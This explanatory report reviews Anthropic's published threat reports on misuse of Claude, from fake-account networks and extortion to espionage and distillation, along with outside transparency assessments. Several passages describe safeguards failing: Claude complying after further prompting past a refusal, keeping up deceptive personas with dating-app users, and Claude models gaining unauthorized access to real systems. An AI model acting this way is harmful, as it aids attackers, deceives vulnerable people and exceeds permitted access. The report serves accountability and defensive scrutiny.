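Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) is dated March 2025 but came out on 23 April. Its main case was a business that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote the posts and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The report also covered a recruitment scam, an attempt to break into security cameras, and a beginner who built malware beyond their own skills. Anthropic banned the users' accounts and said the cases had informed its controls, but it did not describe a specific change for each one.

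The report of 27 August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude's coding tool to steal data from organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic began developing a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method.

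North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, which earned money for the country's weapons programs. About 80% of their use was consistent with their already having a job. Anthropic responded with better tools for matching outside evidence about such groups with activity on its platform. A seller in Britain asked $400 to $1,200 for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not have written the software without Claude. Anthropic (2025) said in its summary of the report that it had introduced new ways to detect malware that users upload, modify or generate.

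*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. With addition, a user who has built working malware gets a meaningful score even if nobody has found a victim. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

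The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues believe attackers are moving from preparing tools to using Claude inside networks they have already broken into, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose these accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about them, so the percentages may not hold for other banned accounts.

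The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 because it had linked its techniques into a largely automated operation. Dozens of medium-risk users used at least as wide a range of techniques. As with the bypass agency, a list of the individual actions would not have revealed how serious the case was, but here the danger was much greater. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to cover behavior associated with high scores and is developing ways to detect long chains of automated actions.

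The largest report, published in September 2026, describes operations that Anthropic disrupted in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026. One area is distillation, which here means secretly using Claude's answers to train a competing model. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report on September 10.

| Area | One of the cases | Anthropic's response besides bans |
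|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Strengthened safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies |
| Influence operations | One person in Bangladesh generated at least 300 false news stories | Built detection for the operation's typical behavior |
| Surveillance | Chinese security offices monitored dissidents at home and abroad | Used the safeguards' failures in developing new ones and in training |
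| Scams and fraud | Dating apps passed off AI personas as people to at least 25,000 users in two weeks | Shared findings with other AI companies, Apple and Google |
| Biological misuse | A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Used the findings to improve safeguards, and called for restricting advanced biology help to trusted users |
| Conventional weapons | A group in Yemen wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development |
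| Distillation | Alibaba took part in more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in about three months | Strengthened classifiers and made Claude's reasoning harder to copy |

The report is fairly open about what went wrong. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions. On the dating apps, Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users revealed a serious illness. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that the company was deceiving its customers for money.

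Classifiers on the stronger models limited the damage by keeping the bird-flu researcher on older, weaker models, where Anthropic estimates that Claude mostly provided clerical help. But the classifier largely let two researchers continue working on toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it needs to know who a user is as well as what the user asks.

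### From fake accounts to a new policy section

Networks of fake accounts appeared in the first threat report, and more appeared in the September 2026 report, which covers nine influence operations. One of these operations belonged to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic linked it to about 70 fake news sites, 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters. The sites used fake journalists and supported different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying.

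The Usage Policy's section on deceptive campaigns, which took effect two months later, closely matches what this network did. LKM's commenters were fake personas, its unnamed customers were hidden sponsors, and it wrote its articles to rank well in search engines.

The older rules already covered such networks, so the change mainly helps the people who apply the policy. A reviewer can now compare the bypass agency's account with a list of specific practices, and the agency can no longer plausibly argue that each comment was harmless.

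Anthropic also built detection methods based on how LKM's operation behaved, because new wording does not make such a network easier to detect. It published a sample of the fake sites so that other companies could act against them. A competitor that organizes its work differently could still evade the detection methods.

### What the cases cannot measure

Threat reports include only the cases that Anthropic detected and decided to publish. Even if Anthropic published every case it caught, forty cases could be 80% of 50 serious operations or 1% of 4,000. The number of published cases can also rise because the team has hired more investigators, even if the amount of misuse hasn't changed.

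In April 2025 Anthropic called its cases representative of broader patterns. By September 2026 it was calling them the most notable and novel it had found, and saying that they "aren't typical misuse". The second description fits the contents better, since they include a missile program, which is not a common use of a chatbot. Because the cases are atypical, the way they are divided among the seven areas doesn't show which kinds of misuse are most common.

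Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Because the search covered a fixed period, it comes closer to a systematic count than a selection of striking cases would. It still left out anyone whose connection to such an institution Anthropic had failed to notice.

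Some traffic is also harder to examine because certain services use Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not keep the content of conversations. Summarizing an account's history is then of little use. The covert access service that Anthropic banned in May 2026 used this arrangement to hide what its customers were asking, and those customers continued to reach Claude through it after the ban.

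Anthropic could estimate how much misuse it misses by having testers run realistic fake operations and counting how many the team finds, but the threat reports give no figure from such a test. The best available clue is how long known operations lasted. At one extreme, a North Korean group created four accounts in October 2024, and automated checks banned two of them before the group sent any prompts. The group then abandoned the other two. It had used internet addresses that outside security researchers had already published, so the checks could recognize them.

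A Chinese group used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic found it through "ad hoc threat hunting", which suggests that its routine systems had missed it. Anthropic then introduced new detection methods.

The LKM case falls in between. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before the sites had built a real audience. But the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025, a fairly obvious sign of coordination, and the report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onward. If those dates are right, the network continued for at least eleven more weeks. It published at least 8,913 articles in all, so "early" fits the size of its audience better than the time Anthropic took to stop it.

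## What outside observers could check, and how they judged it

Almost everything known about the Safeguards team comes from Anthropic, so outsiders need some way to check it. Anthropic can be transparent by describing a process, publishing results, or letting others verify those results. For example, it describes a process when it explains that its spam classifier reads messages and can trigger a warning. It would publish a result if it reported what share of spam the classifier catches. To verify that share, an outsider would have to run the classifier on new examples or examine a sample of its past decisions.

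The August 2025 post describes Anthropic's methods well but gives almost no results. Anthropic names its main methods and several partners, who could at least confirm that they took part. Readers can't tell how many people review accounts, how often the classifiers are wrong, or how long the team usually takes to find a fraud ring. To verify the post's claims, they have little beyond a mention of the bug bounty and pointers to system cards and threat reports.

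Anthropic's other publications fill some of these gaps, for example by reporting error rates for the weapons classifiers. But even its detailed safeguards report of May 2025 is redacted. Anthropic withheld proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. Readers cannot tell which of these reasons explains a particular gap, so they cannot tell whether the omission protects the public or mainly protects the company.

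### How the press received the post

The coverage mostly summarized the post. Design & Reuse's *Anthropic details its AI safety strategy* (2025), published a day later on a site for chip designers, compared the company's approach to a castle with several layers of defense. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, on a site for programmers, followed the original so closely that it kept the company's "we". It also made a small error by listing misinformation among the outside experts' specialties, instead of the child safety and mental health that Anthropic had listed.

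No substantial independent critique of the post seems to have appeared. The post gave critics little to test, since outsiders can't check a statement that a team works closely with experts the way they could check an error rate. The more thorough assessments are of Anthropic as a company, and much of what they cover is not in the post.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The July 2026 edition ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with an overall grade of C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give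 each indicator.

Anthropic had the highest grade in five of the six areas. It received a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its overall grade was unchanged from the previous edition, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C.

None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company enforces its usage policy. The closest ones cover responses to major incidents, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and reporting serious incidents to governments. In its list of highlights, the institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious use but doesn't credit Anthropic, which publishes such reports too. The institute may just have preferred other highlights for Anthropic, such as its published system prompts.

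The index also recommends that Anthropic establish stronger safeguards on military use. Reporters had pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. By the Future of Life Institute's account, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If the chief executive did not know how Claude was used, people outside the company are unlikely to be able to check whether a military customer follows its contract.

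The institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. The C+ is therefore an expert opinion based largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose, and a company with weaker safeguards and better documents could in principle score higher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly from the index that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The institute found that Anthropic was one of four companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous.

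### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to the Safeguards team's work. It awards one point for each of 100 kinds of disclosure, from training data to the enforcement of usage policies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. Two researchers scored all the items independently, agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its scores.

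Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 46 points, which put it fourth behind IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). The average was 41. Anthropic had scored five points more in 2024, but 55 of the indicators were new in 2025, so the drop doesn't show that the company had become more secretive. Anthropic did cooperate less, since it prepared its own report in 2024 but left the job to the researchers in 2025. They searched its public documents with the help of an AI agent they had built on Claude.

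Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points for usage policies. These points cover who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the rules, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ by region. Anthropic earned four of seven points (57%) for monitoring after release, above the average of 43% but below OpenAI's 71%. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the reasons for each score.

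| Monitoring indicator | Point | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | No | A program exists, but its terms are not public |
| Process for reporting flaws | Yes | A published policy explains it |
| Legal protection for researchers | Yes | A promise not to take legal action, which excludes model testing |
| Security incidents | Yes | A form for reports, but no commitment to publish incidents |
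| Misuse incidents | No | Threat reports, but no policy on when to publish them |
| Work with governments | Yes | Tests by US and UK institutes after release |
| User feedback | No | Anthropic collects it but would not summarize it |

Some of these points mean less than they appear to. The index awards the point for legal protection to any company that states its policy clearly, even if the policy gives researchers no protection. Anthropic promises not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith, but the promise doesn't cover testing the model or its content. It therefore doesn't protect someone who wants to measure how often Claude helps with fraud, even though that person could do more than most outsiders to check the August post.

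Anthropic earned the index's point for enforcement statistics by reporting the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals for one half-year. The index's example of a good disclosure breaks violations down by category. Anthropic's figures didn't, so outsiders couldn't tell how many bans were for fraud, weapons or spam. Anthropic also told the researchers it could not disclose how many people use its products each month, which outsiders would need to know to calculate the share of users it bans.

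Anthropic publishes long threat reports but did not get the point for misuse incidents. The indicator requires a policy setting out how the public can report misuse, how quickly the company will respond, and when it will disclose the results. Without such a policy, Anthropic can publish a case or keep it quiet without breaking any rule of its own.

In the index, Wan and colleagues also found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their models' protections work. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

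### The dispute over the threat reports

When Anthropic published its report on the Chinese espionage operation in November 2025, security researchers publicly objected that it contained too little technical evidence. Reports on hacking groups usually list indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. Other organizations can search their own records for these traces to check whether the same group has attacked them, and rival researchers can use them to test a claim about who was responsible. Without them, readers had to take Anthropic's word that the group worked for the Chinese state and that Claude had carried out most of the attack.

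The critics also pointed to Anthropic's interest in making its models look powerful. An account of Claude doing most of the work for a team of spies advertises Claude's abilities as well as warning about misuse. This is a good reason to want more evidence, though it doesn't make the account false. Anthropic also included unflattering details, such as Claude believing the attackers' cover story and inventing passwords. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands in total, often several per second. Outsiders could not have found the mistake themselves because they didn't have the logs.

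Anthropic's general answer is that it shares evidence privately, with the authorities and industry partners, "where appropriate". It also says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use. When the transparency researchers asked about breaches of its own systems, the company replied that publishing them could reveal its weak points to attackers and would tie up its security staff with worried customers. That argument is reasonable for its own breaches but much weaker for the espionage case, because a list of the attackers' addresses would reveal little about Anthropic's defenses. Private sharing helps the partners who receive the evidence, but everyone else has to trust both those partners and Anthropic.

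The September 2026 threat report is considerably better on this point because it includes details that independent researchers can look for. For the suspected Russian espionage group, Anthropic names five pieces of Windows malware, an Android surveillance program and a set of iPhone exploits, and includes a section on indicators of compromise. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for a known Russian hacking operation, and cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi. In a case of data theft and extortion, Anthropic gives one operator's aliases and a web domain that imitated the French national police.

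This answers the objection about the attackers but only part of the objection about Claude. A file's fingerprint can show that a piece of malware exists and reached a victim's computer, but usually not that Claude wrote it. In another extortion case, hackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider, and Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". The evidence for that claim is in the conversation logs, which outsiders cannot see.

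Anthropic also still has a commercial interest in what it reports. It says that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This could well be true, because those models have additional safeguards, but it is also what a company selling them would want to report.

An independent investigator could settle much of this by reading a sample of the logs under a confidentiality agreement. After three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, Anthropic announced plans to work with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. A similar review of one case from a threat report would let someone other than Anthropic judge how much of the work Claude had done.

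### What the law requires and what governments test

Most of Anthropic's disclosures are voluntary. Anthropic (2025) introduced its Transparency Hub, the website where it publishes its ban figures, as an account of how it was meeting voluntary commitments. Anthropic can therefore decide what to count and how to break down the figures.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies less choice about what to disclose. It requires online services that carry or store other people's content to publish reports on how they moderate it. These reports must cover the action a service takes on its own initiative, the complaints it receives and its decisions on them. Services that moderate content automatically must also give indicators of their systems' accuracy and possible error rate, the kind of information the August post lacked. All services must use standard templates, which makes it easier to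 compare companies.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, which covers May to December 2025, describes the company's detection systems, user reports and action against accounts. It also says that Anthropic and its outside search provider block web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited content, such as child sexual abuse material, a safeguard the August post does not mention.

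The report is narrow because the Act covers only certain features of Claude.ai and not the API. The Act requires companies to publish their figures, but it relies mostly on them to report accurately. Only the largest services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must have yearly independent audits.

Government institutes have checked a much narrower subject, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, the post says the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and that Anthropic's engineers used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

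This is the strongest outside check on any part of the team's work, because skilled people from another organization tried to break a safeguard and succeeded. But the public knows of these results mainly through Anthropic's summary. The tests were also limited to getting past the classifiers, so they don't show whether the team bans the right accounts or how many influence operations it misses.

Outside findings can have serious consequences. One about a 2026 model's safeguards preceded temporary US export limits, and the Future of Life Institute records that the Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its June release. But Anthropic can turn some testers away. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported for Semafor on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British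 AI safety institute. Coverage of Anthropic's most detailed threat report so far appeared the next day.
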